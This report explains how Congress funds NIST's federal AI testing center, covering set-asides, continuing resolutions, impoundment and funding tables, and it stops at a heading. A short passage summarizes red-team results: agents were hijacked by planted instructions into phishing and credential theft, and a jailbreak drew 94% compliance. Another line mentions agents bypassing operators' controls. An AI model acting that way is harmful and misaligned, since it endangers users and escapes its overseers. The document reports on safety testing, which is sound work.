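# How Congress funds federal AI safety and standards bodies, and what the funding does to their capacity to test AI systems

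## The federal AI testing center and the yearly vote on its money

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or "the Center") is the office where the United States government tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It has been the same office since 2023, under three names. Congress gives it about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). No permanent law guarantees that sum, and Congress votes on it every year in a much larger bill that also pays for the FBI, the federal prisons and NASA.

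### Origin, names and mandate

The Center began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST soon after President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, on October 30, 2023. In the order, Biden cited the technology's promise as well as dangers ranging from fraud and lost jobs to threats to national security. An executive order is a President's instruction to federal agencies, and the next President can withdraw it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute.

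NIST is a laboratory agency and does not regulate AI companies. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026) describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. The Center is housed at NIST and has the same non-regulatory role.

In June 2025 Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. He gave the Center six duties. It was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and run unclassified evaluations (structured tests) of capabilities that may endanger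 national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and check the adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. Finally, it was to help write guidelines and voluntary standards, coordinate testing with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

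The Center took its present name after an order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which Trump directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that Trump defined the new term as whatever the U.S. Code already calls artificial intelligence and exempted statutory documents. The Center's duties on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Readers of the budget papers will therefore find one office under several names, and Congress may well keep using the older terms, as Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted.

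The Center can work with American companies only if they consent. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Center's scientists examine unreleased models from partners including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, Lutnick said people want to know whether someone has checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards for manufacturers. The Center can test the models that companies share with it, but it cannot require companies to meet standards.

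In June 2026 Trump set up a framework for frontier developers, who build the most capable models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, this framework is also voluntary, and the National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The Center is therefore no longer the only federal body involved in testing, though it remains the official point of contact for industry.

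### Writing standards and testing models

People debating the Center's budget often don't distinguish its testing from its work on standards. NIST uses "standard" to mean a written agreement on terms, methods or requirements. In the United States, private bodies lead the writing of standards, NIST contributes research and drafts, and companies can mostly choose whether to follow the result. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that one group in NIST's AI consortium, which includes about 280 companies, universities and other organizations, will prepare "zero drafts", early texts that NIST then submits to the private process. It is hard to judge how much the consortium has produced, because NIST had published no records of its meetings or accomplishments as of May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for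 members*.

The Center also writes guidance. In early 2026 it sought comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". By early December NIST was taking comments on another of the Center's drafts, on how to measure "uplift", which is how much help from an AI system increases what a person can do.

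Testing instead produces a finding about one model at one date. Each activity informs the other. In October 2026 the Center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw partly on the Center's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. That experience makes the guidance more useful.

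Still, a small office has to set priorities, and the Center's political supporters disagree about whether it should focus on testing models or developing standards. MeriTalk reports an exchange at a House hearing in 2026 between Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was preparing a bill to make the Center permanent, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Obernolte called the Center's model evaluations essential because the agencies that regulate particular industries could draw on them. Kratsios wanted the Center to focus on standards, which he regards as NIST's strength. The choice affects how much money the Center needs. Writing guidance takes specialists and time, but testing also requires computing power and access to the model, and it requires them again with each new release.

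The Center's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, is an example of its work. The Center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the Center had built others with universities and other federal agencies. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the Center ran the models from those weights rather than through the company's own service. The Center didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek to do this, but it would have needed one to test an unreleased American model.

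NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest on software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. The Center also tested agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf with tools such as email. When it planted malicious instructions for the agents to encounter, those built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login credentials. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with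 8% for the American reference models.

Lutnick summarized the results as "American AI dominates", but the measurements support a narrower claim about seven models in the autumn of 2025. Part of that claim no longer held by April 2026, when the Center tested a successor, DeepSeek V4. NIST reported that V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months but was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, NIST (2026) cautioned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. That caution also applies to the jailbreak figures. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out a month after the model did and is the latest on the Center's page, because the Center has stopped publishing its test results, though it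 still publishes guidance.

### A dollar's path through the budget year

Because findings go out of date this fast, the Center needs continuing funding, but Congress has to renew that funding. The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026.

An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program. It may state how much money Congress should later provide, but it does not supply any. An appropriation is a law that permits an agency to commit public money for stated purposes within a stated time. A bill like Obernolte's is an authorization, so it could make the Center permanent without funding it.

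Congress appropriates money through accounts, each with its own legal purpose. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides dated June 16, 2026, lists NIST's three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories and the Center, Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturing programs, and Construction of Research Facilities covers buildings. For FY2026, Congress put $1,249.2 million into STRS. Of that, $405.3 million went to outside projects picked by members of Congress, which left $843.9 million for NIST's own laboratory programs. The Center receives a little over 1% of the laboratory money.

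The Center's funding starts as a line in a proposal that NIST sends to the Commerce Department. The department adjusts the proposal to fit its own priorities and those of the administration, then sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB can raise, cut or remove any line before the President sends the combined request to Congress. OMB and the White House science office also issue a memo each year on research priorities to guide what agencies ask for. The proposals count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full-time for a year, or two people each working half-time.

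The FY2027 request shows how much the Center's proposed funding can change at this stage, which takes place almost entirely inside the executive branch. Gates and Szakal put the Center's current funding at $11.0 million, and the President asked for $28.0 million. The administration singled out the Center for growth, since the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

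A budget request is not binding. In each chamber of Congress, an Appropriations subcommittee drafts its own version of the bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies and amends it in sessions known as markups. The bill then goes to the full committee and the chamber. The Center competes for money with everything else in the bill, which totaled $82.619 billion for FY2026, according to James. Of that total, $10 million is about 12 cents in every $1,000. Few members will have reason to look at the Center's line in the bill, so a few interested members or their staff can decide its funding.

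The House and Senate then reconcile their versions, and the President signs the final act. The act gives one sum for the whole STRS account. The Center's figure appears in the explanatory statement, which congressional appropriations leaders publish with the act to divide its large sums into specific amounts and give instructions. An amount that Congress directs to one activity this way is called a set-aside. It may be a minimum ("no less than"), which lets the agency spend more, or a maximum ("up to"), which lets it spend less.

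Even after the president signs the act, the money is delayed while NIST draws up a plan for how it will use each account and the executive branch reviews the plan. Trump signed the FY2026 act on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. In their June slides, Gates and Szakal still listed the spending plan as under review, with little more than three months of the fiscal year left.

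In June 2026, NIST's budget officials were working on three fiscal years at once. The FY2026 plan was under review, the FY2027 bill had been through a House markup, and work on the FY2028 request had just begun. Money in the FY2028 request cannot reach the Center before October 2027, about 15 months after that work began. If Congress is as late as it was for FY2026, the wait will be 19 months. Congress is late often enough that it routinely passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. In early December 2026, the government was running on one due to expire on December 11, and the Center still did not know whether it would get its increase.

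The companies whose systems the Center tests spend billions of dollars a year and release new models every few months, while the Center has about $10 million and must guess more than a year ahead what it will need. How much testing can it do with that sum, and would a larger one let it test more or report its findings more freely?

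## What a budget line obliges the government to spend, and when

The $10 million that Congress sets aside for the Center is a maximum, so NIST can give the Center less. The figure also appears in the explanatory statement, not in the law itself. The Center's managers therefore can't count on the full $10 million, and for several months of most years they can't count on more than a fraction of it.

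### A maximum inside a minimum

The Center is funded through STRS, NIST's laboratory account, and has no account of its own. The FY2026 act, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), has a single paragraph on STRS. In it, Congress reserved money for its members' own projects, capped NIST's spending on official receptions at $5,000 and allowed the agency to provide local transportation for its summer undergraduate researchers, but did not mention AI or the Center.

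Congress put its instructions about AI in the explanatory statement. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, they direct "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding NIST's AI efforts through the Center, for research, standards and testing.

The $55 million covers AI work across all of NIST, including the Center's $10 million. A group of House members read the figures this way in an April 2026 letter asking the leaders of the Appropriations Committee to fully fund NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The $55 million is easy to mistake for the Center's budget, but doing so overstates that budget more than fivefold.

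NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI in the year, but the phrase "up to $10,000,000" allows it to spend nothing on the Center. It could therefore follow the wording of both phrases by spending the entire $55 million in its other laboratories, though that would defeat the obvious purpose of naming the Center.

So far the Center seems to have received more than the maximum. Gates and Szakal list $11.0 million for it, which is $1 million over, and give no reason for the difference. The maximum may cover only the money for expanding NIST's AI efforts, and the Center may also draw on other laboratory funds. If so, the set-aside slightly understates the Center's funding. Or NIST may have given the Center more than the statement allows. Whether NIST is permitted to do that depends on how far the statement binds it.

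### The legal force of the explanatory statement

Congress can make a spending instruction legally binding by writing it into the appropriations act. If the act provides only a lump sum, the agency may divide the money as it likes among the purposes of the account. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, applied this rule in 1975 in a decision known as LTV Aerospace. In their conference report, House and Senate negotiators had told the Navy to use its money for a new fighter to adapt the plane the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked a different design, and LTV Aerospace, which had lost the contract, protested that the Navy had no right to spend the money that way. The Comptroller General ruled that the Navy had broken no law, because the condition was in the report but not in the act.

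The Supreme Court applied the same rule in Lincoln v. Vigil in 1993. For several years the Indian Health Service had used part of a lump sum to run a program for children with disabilities in the Southwest, which it repeatedly described to Congress. It then closed the program to move the staff to a nationwide effort, and families who had relied on it sued. The Court held unanimously that judges could not review the decision because the agency decides how to divide a lump sum. It added that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may face political consequences.

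Like that program, the Center is one activity within a large account, and Congress knows about it and expects it to continue. A company, researcher or member of Congress who sued to make NIST spend $10 million on the Center would probably lose.

Section 4 of the FY2026 act gives the explanatory statement "the same effect" on the allocation of funds as a joint explanatory statement from a conference committee, the group of negotiators who settle differences between the two chambers. The Comptroller General found that the Navy's instruction, which also came from a conference committee, was not binding, so agencies have no legal duty to follow the FY2026 statement either.

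The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025) describes the usual solution, incorporation by reference, in which Congress gives a passage of the statement the force of law by referring to it in the act. The Congressional Record shows that Congress did this several times in the FY2026 act. For economic development grants, the act requires the Commerce Department to spend $400 million "for the purposes and in the amounts specified" in a table in the statement. Similar language covers about $4.9 billion at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), science education at the National Science Foundation, and the members' own projects at NIST. For NIST's manufacturing programs, Congress wrote the amounts, $175 million and $37 million, into the act itself.

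The bill uses binding language for other programs, including programs at NIST, but not for AI. That omission is good evidence that the Center's set-aside has no statutory force. Congress could give it that force by adding one clause to the STRS paragraph, such as "of which not less than $10,000,000 shall be for" the Center.

The freedom this leaves NIST can also help the Center. An administration that favors the Center can move laboratory money toward it without a new law, and the present one has asked for a large increase. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of slides from March, describes one such choice. The agency planned to protect critical and emerging technology, communications, cybersecurity and measurement services, and to spread that year's reduction in laboratory money across its other work. But an office that depends on such choices can lose money quickly if priorities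 change.

### Notices, spending plans and political cost

In practice, agencies mostly follow the directions in explanatory statements. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies may treat these directions as "practically binding", and Congress has ways to encourage agencies to follow them.

Reprogramming means moving money from one activity to another within an account. Section 505 of the FY2026 act requires an agency to notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 30 days before it uses a reprogramming to start or eliminate a program, to cut a program's money or staff by 5%, or to increase a program by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less. For a $10 million program, 5% is $500,000, so a $1 million increase or cut would be large enough to require notice.

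A cut to the Center might still fall outside the rule. If the statement allows "up to" $10 million, NIST can argue that it always planned to spend $8 million and so has cut nothing. A minimum would make that argument much harder. Section 505 also covers reprogrammings that reorganize or rename offices, so it may have applied when the Center changed its name in autumn 2026. The public rarely sees reprogramming notices, according to the Congressional Research Service.

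The statement contains stricter terms than the act. According to Federal Budget IQ, these include requirements that agencies follow the statement's directions, give 45 days' notice of layoffs, and get the committees' approval before cutting any program it lists. The approval requirement is legally weak. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can bind the executive branch only by passing a law through both chambers and presenting it to the President, so a committee can't veto an agency's decision by itself. The 30-day notice requirement doesn't have this weakness, because Congress put it in the act.

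Congress also requires spending plans. Section 528 required the Commerce Department to send the committees a plan, signed by the Secretary, within 45 days of the act becoming law. Trump signed the act on January 23, 2026, so the plan was due by March 9. The plan is important to the Center because it sets the actual amount within "up to $10 million." More than three months after the deadline, Gates and Szakal still listed the plan as under review, but their entry is only a label on a timeline and doesn't show how late the plan was or who was holding it.

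The same was true of other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two Appropriations Committees, complained to OMB in May 2025 that several agencies had missed the deadline for their plans. They also wrote that some plans gave no funding levels for hundreds of programs or left out dozens altogether.

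Appropriators have influence mainly because they write another bill every year, and late plans weaken that influence. A subcommittee that believes NIST has given the Center too little money can turn the maximum into a legally binding minimum, restrict how the Commerce Department uses other money, or refuse an increase the department wants. But it has to know what NIST has spent. Federal Budget IQ points out that the committees were supposed to have the FY2026 plans before they held hearings and made their first decisions on FY2027. The House had already marked up its FY2027 bill by the time of Gates and Szakal's slides in June.

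The Center's budget line is small, which weakens this pressure further. Cutting the manufacturing program, which has centers across the country, would provoke many members of Congress, while a $2 million shortfall at the Center might bring only a question at a hearing.

### What a stopgap law releases

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides how quickly an agency can use its appropriation. Before the agency can use the money, OMB apportions it, dividing each account by time period, function or program. The Antideficiency Act requires this so that agencies do not spend all their money too early in the year. Agencies then "obligate" the money by committing the government to pay, for instance by signing a contract.

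OMB also apportions money under a continuing resolution (CR). Trump signed the current CR on September 2, 2026, and it runs through December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's August text, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), continues most programs at the rate and under the conditions of the FY2026 acts.

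OMB's *Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025) explains how agencies turn a yearly rate into an amount they can use. OMB normally releases a share of the account in proportion to the part of the year that the CR covers. A CR that runs from October 1 to December 11 covers 72 of 365 days, or 19.73% of the year. For the whole STRS account, at the FY2026 rate of $1,249.2 million, that share is about $246 million.

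If NIST passes on the same share to the Center, the Center would get $1.97 million for the 72 days at a rate of $10 million a year, or $5.52 million at the $28 million the President requested. The table also shows what would happen if Congress extended the CR to January 30, the date the previous year's stopgap was due to expire.

| Period | Days | Share of the year | At $10 million a year | At $28 million a year |
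|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | 72 | 19.73% | $1.97 million | $5.52 million |
| October 1, 2026 to January 30, 2027 | 122 | 33.43% | $3.34 million | $9.36 million |
| Full fiscal year | 365 | 100% | $10 million | $28 million |

These amounts for the Center are illustrative, not legal limits, because OMB applies the percentage to the whole account and doesn't require an agency to apply it to each activity. NIST could give the Center $4 million in October and make other laboratories wait for their funds. But those laboratories have to meet their own payrolls from the same $246 million, so a proportional share is a reasonable planning assumption.

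The Center could still receive the $3.55 million difference between the two rates over 72 days. If Congress later approves $28 million for FY2027, the full amount becomes available for the rest of the year. Congress also provides STRS money "to remain available until expended", so it doesn't expire and NIST can carry unspent money into the next year. But the Center can't recover the lost time. If a company releases a model in October and the Center can't afford to test it until April, the results will come after six months of public use, and perhaps after the company has replaced the model.

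A CR also restricts what agencies can do with the money. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's text, Section 104 forbids them to start any project or activity for which they had no funding the previous year, and Section 110 allows them only "the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going. The Center had money for testing in FY2026, so it can presumably keep testing under the CR, including models that did not exist a year earlier. Under OMB's rules, work that an agency had authority to do the year before does not count as a new start, even if the agency never began it. An entirely new kind of program, such as an office might begin after its budget nearly tripled, would probably have to wait.

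Large purchases are difficult as well. An agency can ask OMB for more than its proportional share, but OMB agrees only in extraordinary circumstances. It accepts three grounds: a regular seasonal pattern of spending, a program that began late in the previous year and now needs money for a full one, and the protection of life or federal property. It refuses requests made only so that an agency can sign full-year contracts at the start of the year, which would seem to rule out a request from the Center to buy a year's computing time in October. A separate exception lets agencies spend faster on salaries to avoid furloughs (unpaid leave) once they have cut or deferred other administrative costs, but it doesn't help them hire more staff.

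NIST also cannot safely spend everything that OMB releases. If the final appropriation is smaller than what an agency has already committed, OMB expects the agency to return purchases and cancel orders and grants until it is back within the limit. The President has requested a cut to NIST's laboratories for FY2027, which gives NIST a reason to spend slowly in the autumn.

### Anomalies

Congress can exempt a program from the general terms of a continuing resolution through an anomaly, a provision that gives the program more money, faster access to its money, or permission to do something new. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text has dozens of anomalies. One lets the Census Bureau spend faster to build and test its systems for the 2030 census, and another keeps NOAA's next weather satellites on their launch schedule. A third lets the Treasury Department pay for hosting a G7 summit "as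 proposed in the fiscal year 2027 President's Budget". The Treasury could therefore begin work from the President's FY2027 request before Congress passed an FY2027 appropriation for the summit.

NIST has no anomaly in that text, so the Center did not get early access to its proposed increase. An anomaly for the Center is harder to write because the Center has no account of its own. Anomalies usually raise the funding rate for an account, and extra money for STRS would reach the Center only if NIST chose to send it there or Congress named the Center in the provision.

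The request would also have to pass through several offices on a tight schedule. OMB asks agencies for their anomalies at least three months before the fiscal year begins and may give them only a week to answer. If a CR expires before the end of January, OMB asks again, and agencies may have as little as 24 hours. OMB would have asked for anomalies for a successor to the December 11 stopgap by November 11. For the Center to benefit, NIST and the Commerce Department would each have had to put an office with $10 million ahead of larger programs, and OMB and Congress would have had to agree.

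Having no account of its own gives the Center one small advantage, because a House bill with nothing for the Center would not cut off its funds during the CR. If either chamber's committee has approved a bill with no money for an account, OMB releases nothing for that account under the CR unless the agency submits a special request. OMB doesn't apply this rule to a single activity within an account that does have money.

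### When a stopgap lasts all year

Sometimes Congress passes a continuing resolution (CR) for the rest of the fiscal year instead of finishing the regular appropriations bills. The Congressional Research Service counts four fiscal years since 2000 in which at least some agencies ran on a full-year CR: 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025. The FY2025 CR covered all 12 regular bills.

Recent full-year continuing resolutions have come without an explanatory statement, which matters for a program that exists in the budget only because of one. An earlier year's statement may still give some indication of what Congress wants, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it is unclear how closely agencies follow it. It is also unclear when an agency has to report a reprogramming, since there may be no agreed starting amount to measure the change from.

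In other respects agencies have more freedom under a full-year CR than under a short one. OMB's *FY 2025 Full-Year Continuing Resolution Assumptions*, sent to Congress as technical advice, assumed that agencies would be able to start new activities, unless Congress had specifically prohibited them the year before, and to depart from the previous year's limits on individual programs.

If Congress funded all of FY2027 in this way, the STRS account would stay at roughly its FY2026 level, apart from any anomalies and the loss of members' projects, which recent full-year CRs have dropped. The Center would not automatically stay at $10 million, because the maximum isn't law. NIST could in principle raise the Center's funding to $28 million out of its laboratory money, after giving the committees any notice that the reprogramming rule required. The other laboratories would lose $18 million, about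 2% of NIST's FY2026 laboratory money. The appropriators might object, and would have good reason to if they had recently declined to approve the increase.

### The shutdown of autumn 2025

If Congress passes neither a regular appropriation nor a continuing resolution, agencies must stop work except where the law allows them to continue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, a funding gap at the start of FY2026 lasted 42 days, from October 1 to November 11, 2025, and affected agencies under all 12 regular bills. Congress then funded NIST and many other agencies through January 30, 2026, and the full-year act followed on January 23.

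NIST therefore had no new money for the first 42 days of the fiscal year, and then had stopgap money at the previous year's rate for the next 72. The Center published its DeepSeek evaluation on September 30, the day before funding lapsed. Any follow-up that needed FY2026 money could not begin until mid-November.

A shutdown doesn't save money on salaries, because Congress gives furloughed federal employees back pay. The 42-day shutdown lasted 11.5% of a year, so for each employee furloughed the whole time, the government paid that share of a year's salary and got no work in return.

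Because STRS funds do not expire, NIST may have a balance from an earlier full-year appropriation that it can keep using during a gap, which can soften the effect. Under OMB's rule, however, once a short-term CR runs out and nothing replaces it, agencies can't commit whatever they have left from it, even in accounts whose money normally doesn't expire. If the stopgap lapsed on December 11, 2026, NIST would lose access to any uncommitted part of its $246 million until Congress acted again. A CR encourages agencies to be cautious about committing money, but those that had committed the least would have the most frozen.

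### Withheld and canceled money

The President can also delay money that Congress has already approved. Congress limited this power in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars it had appropriated. A President who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress to rescind them, and may withhold them for 45 days of congressional session while it decides. If Congress does not pass a law canceling the funds, the President must release them. The President may also defer spending within the fiscal year for certain practical reasons, such as preparing for contingencies, but not because he disagrees with the program. The Comptroller General reports violations to Congress and can sue to have the money released.

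Trump tested these limits in August 2025 by asking Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were over. The Comptroller General's office considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. In September the Supreme Court nevertheless let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit continued.

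The same tactic would do less damage to the Center because STRS money does not expire. The administration could hold the money past September 30, but NIST would still have it when the 45 days ended. The Center would lose several months of testing.

However, Congress can more easily take back unspent money of this kind. The Congressional Record shows that in the FY2026 act, Congress canceled $60 million in economic development funds, all from earlier appropriations with no expiration date. It canceled nothing at NIST. If delays left a large balance in STRS, appropriators looking for savings might well take money from it.

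For the Center, the bigger gap in the Impoundment Control Act is that the Act protects only the money Congress has put into law, which here means the STRS account as a whole, not the Center's share of it. Suppose a future administration lost interest in testing AI, and NIST gave the Center $4 million and spent the other $6 million on quantum research. NIST would have spent the whole appropriation lawfully and withheld nothing, so the Comptroller General would have no case to bring. The appropriators could complain and write the Center's amount into the next year's act.

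## Funding for AI work at NIST, year by year

Since the Center's founding, Congress has passed two regular appropriations acts for NIST, for FY2024 and FY2026, and each set aside up to $10 million for the Center. For FY2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead. President Biden requested an increase of about $48 million for the Center for FY2025, and President Trump has requested raising its funding to about $27 million for FY2027.

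Amounts are in millions of dollars. "Laboratory money" means the STRS account excluding the outside projects that members of Congress pick. A dash does not mean zero, because committees usually list AI amounts in the reports that accompany their bills, separately from the totals shown here.

| Year and stage | NIST total | Laboratory money | All AI work at NIST | The Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
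| FY2024 enacted | 1,460.0 | 857.2 | — | up to 10 |
| FY2025 request | — | — | — | about 48 more |
| FY2025 full-year CR | 1,156.9 | 857.2 | 51.0 | no new set-aside |
| FY2026 request | 831.9 | 707.2 | — | — |
| FY2026 House bill | about 1,280 | about 707 | — | — |
| FY2026 Senate bill | about 1,600 | — | — | — |
| FY2026 enacted | 1,847.1 | 843.9 | at least 55 | up to 10 |
| FY2027 request | 853.9 | 729.2 | 73.0 | about 27 |
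| FY2027 House bill | 1,299.8 | 725.4 | — | — |
| FY2027 Senate draft | about 1,100 | — | — | — |

### From the first AI money to FY2025

Congress directed money in NIST's Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) account to AI for several years before NIST had a center for testing AI. NIST used the money to study how to measure AI systems and to write its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, which it published in January 2023.

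The early amounts are hard to compare from year to year. NIST's budget requests used to divide STRS into three broad parts: laboratory programs, corporate services, and standards coordination and special programs. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, explains that the FY2027 request replaced these with seven programs organized by field. AI now has its own line in one of them, and NIST recalculated that line's amounts back to FY2025.

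Congress first funded the Center in the FY2024 act, which it passed in March 2024, a few months after the Commerce Department founded the Center as an institute. In the same act, Congress cut NIST's total budget from about $1.6 billion to $1.46 billion, so NIST had to start the new office with less money overall.

Biden's FY2025 request would have added about $48 million for the institute and related AI work, nearly five times the first set-aside. The full-year continuing resolution that followed kept NIST's laboratory funding at $857.2 million, according to Gates and Szakal, so any increase for the Center would have had to come from other laboratories' budgets.

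The STRS account fell by about a fifth that year, from $1,080.0 million to $857.2 million. The entire $222.8 million drop came from removing members' projects. Across the wider bill, the CR reduced several accounts by removing the community projects that Congress had funded in FY2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million AI line in FY2025, about three-quarters, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It had 81 positions for AI work but employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025, which may explain part of the gap. Across the STRS account as a whole, NIST committed an amount equal to 98% of the year's appropriation.

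Because STRS money does not expire, NIST could carry the remainder forward. It planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in FY2026, $14.0 million more than that year's funding and 83% more than it committed the year before. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the Center itself may have spent everything it had. Still, they show that an appropriation may not reflect how much work is done in the same year.

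### FY2026: a bigger agency with less for its laboratories

Trump's first budget request after returning to office would have cut NIST by $325 million, to $831.9 million. Laboratory funding would have fallen by $150 million, to $707.2 million. MeriTalk reports that the administration defended the cut by claiming NIST had funded school or college curricula promoting "a radical climate agenda".

At a markup in July 2025, House appropriators raised NIST's budget by nearly $123 million, to $1.28 billion, but kept the President's proposed cut to its laboratories. Their $980 million for STRS included nearly $273 million for members' projects, which left about $707 million for the laboratories, the same as in the President's request. The net increase thus combined $273 million in new projects with a $150 million cut to the laboratories.

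The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2026 spending bill 19 to 10 on July 17, 2025. The bill included $1.6 billion for NIST, an increase of $447 million (Friedman 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*). About $1 billion of that was for the Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) account, which had $857.2 million in FY2025, so roughly $300 million of the increase was for NIST's other accounts.

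Negotiators released a compromise in early January 2026. The House passed it on January 8 and the Senate on January 15, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026), and Trump signed it into law as Public Law 119-74. The act gives NIST $1,847.1 million, more than either chamber had proposed, apparently because negotiators combined the two chambers' projects. For instance, the House total had no room for construction projects at NIST, but the final act includes $257.9 million for them.

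Gates and Szakal's figures make it possible to break down the change from FY2025:

| Part of NIST's budget | Change from FY2025 to FY2026 |
|---|---|
| Members' research projects (STRS) | +$405.3 million |
| Members' construction projects | +$257.9 million |
| Maintenance and repair of NIST's buildings | +$40.2 million |
| NIST's own laboratory programs | −$13.3 million |
| Manufacturing programs | no change |
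| Total | +$690.2 million (after rounding) |

Members' projects account for 96% of the increase. NIST passes this money on to outside institutions, so the Center can't use any of it to hire evaluators or rent computers. NIST's budget lists no staff positions for the $405.3 million in research projects.

This was easy to miss at the time. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, written on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a "major increase" for NIST, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. The advocacy group had organized a letter in favor of more money for the agency, and its president took the bill as a sign that both parties were prioritizing American leadership in AI. MacKenzie also described the $55 million for AI as a maximum, although Congress had set it as a minimum. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* listed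 about $1.25 billion for research in areas such as quantum science and cybersecurity, which is correct only if the members' projects count as NIST's research.

NIST's AI budget line rose almost 10%, from $51.0 million to $56.0 million, while total laboratory funding fell 1.6%. The number of AI positions rose from 81 to 93, even as NIST cut total STRS positions from 2,675 to 2,450.

However, Congress left the Center's maximum at $10 million. Congress also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models, according to MeriTalk. The Center had published its first DeepSeek evaluation three months earlier, so Congress was partly asking for work the Center already did.

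### The FY2027 request

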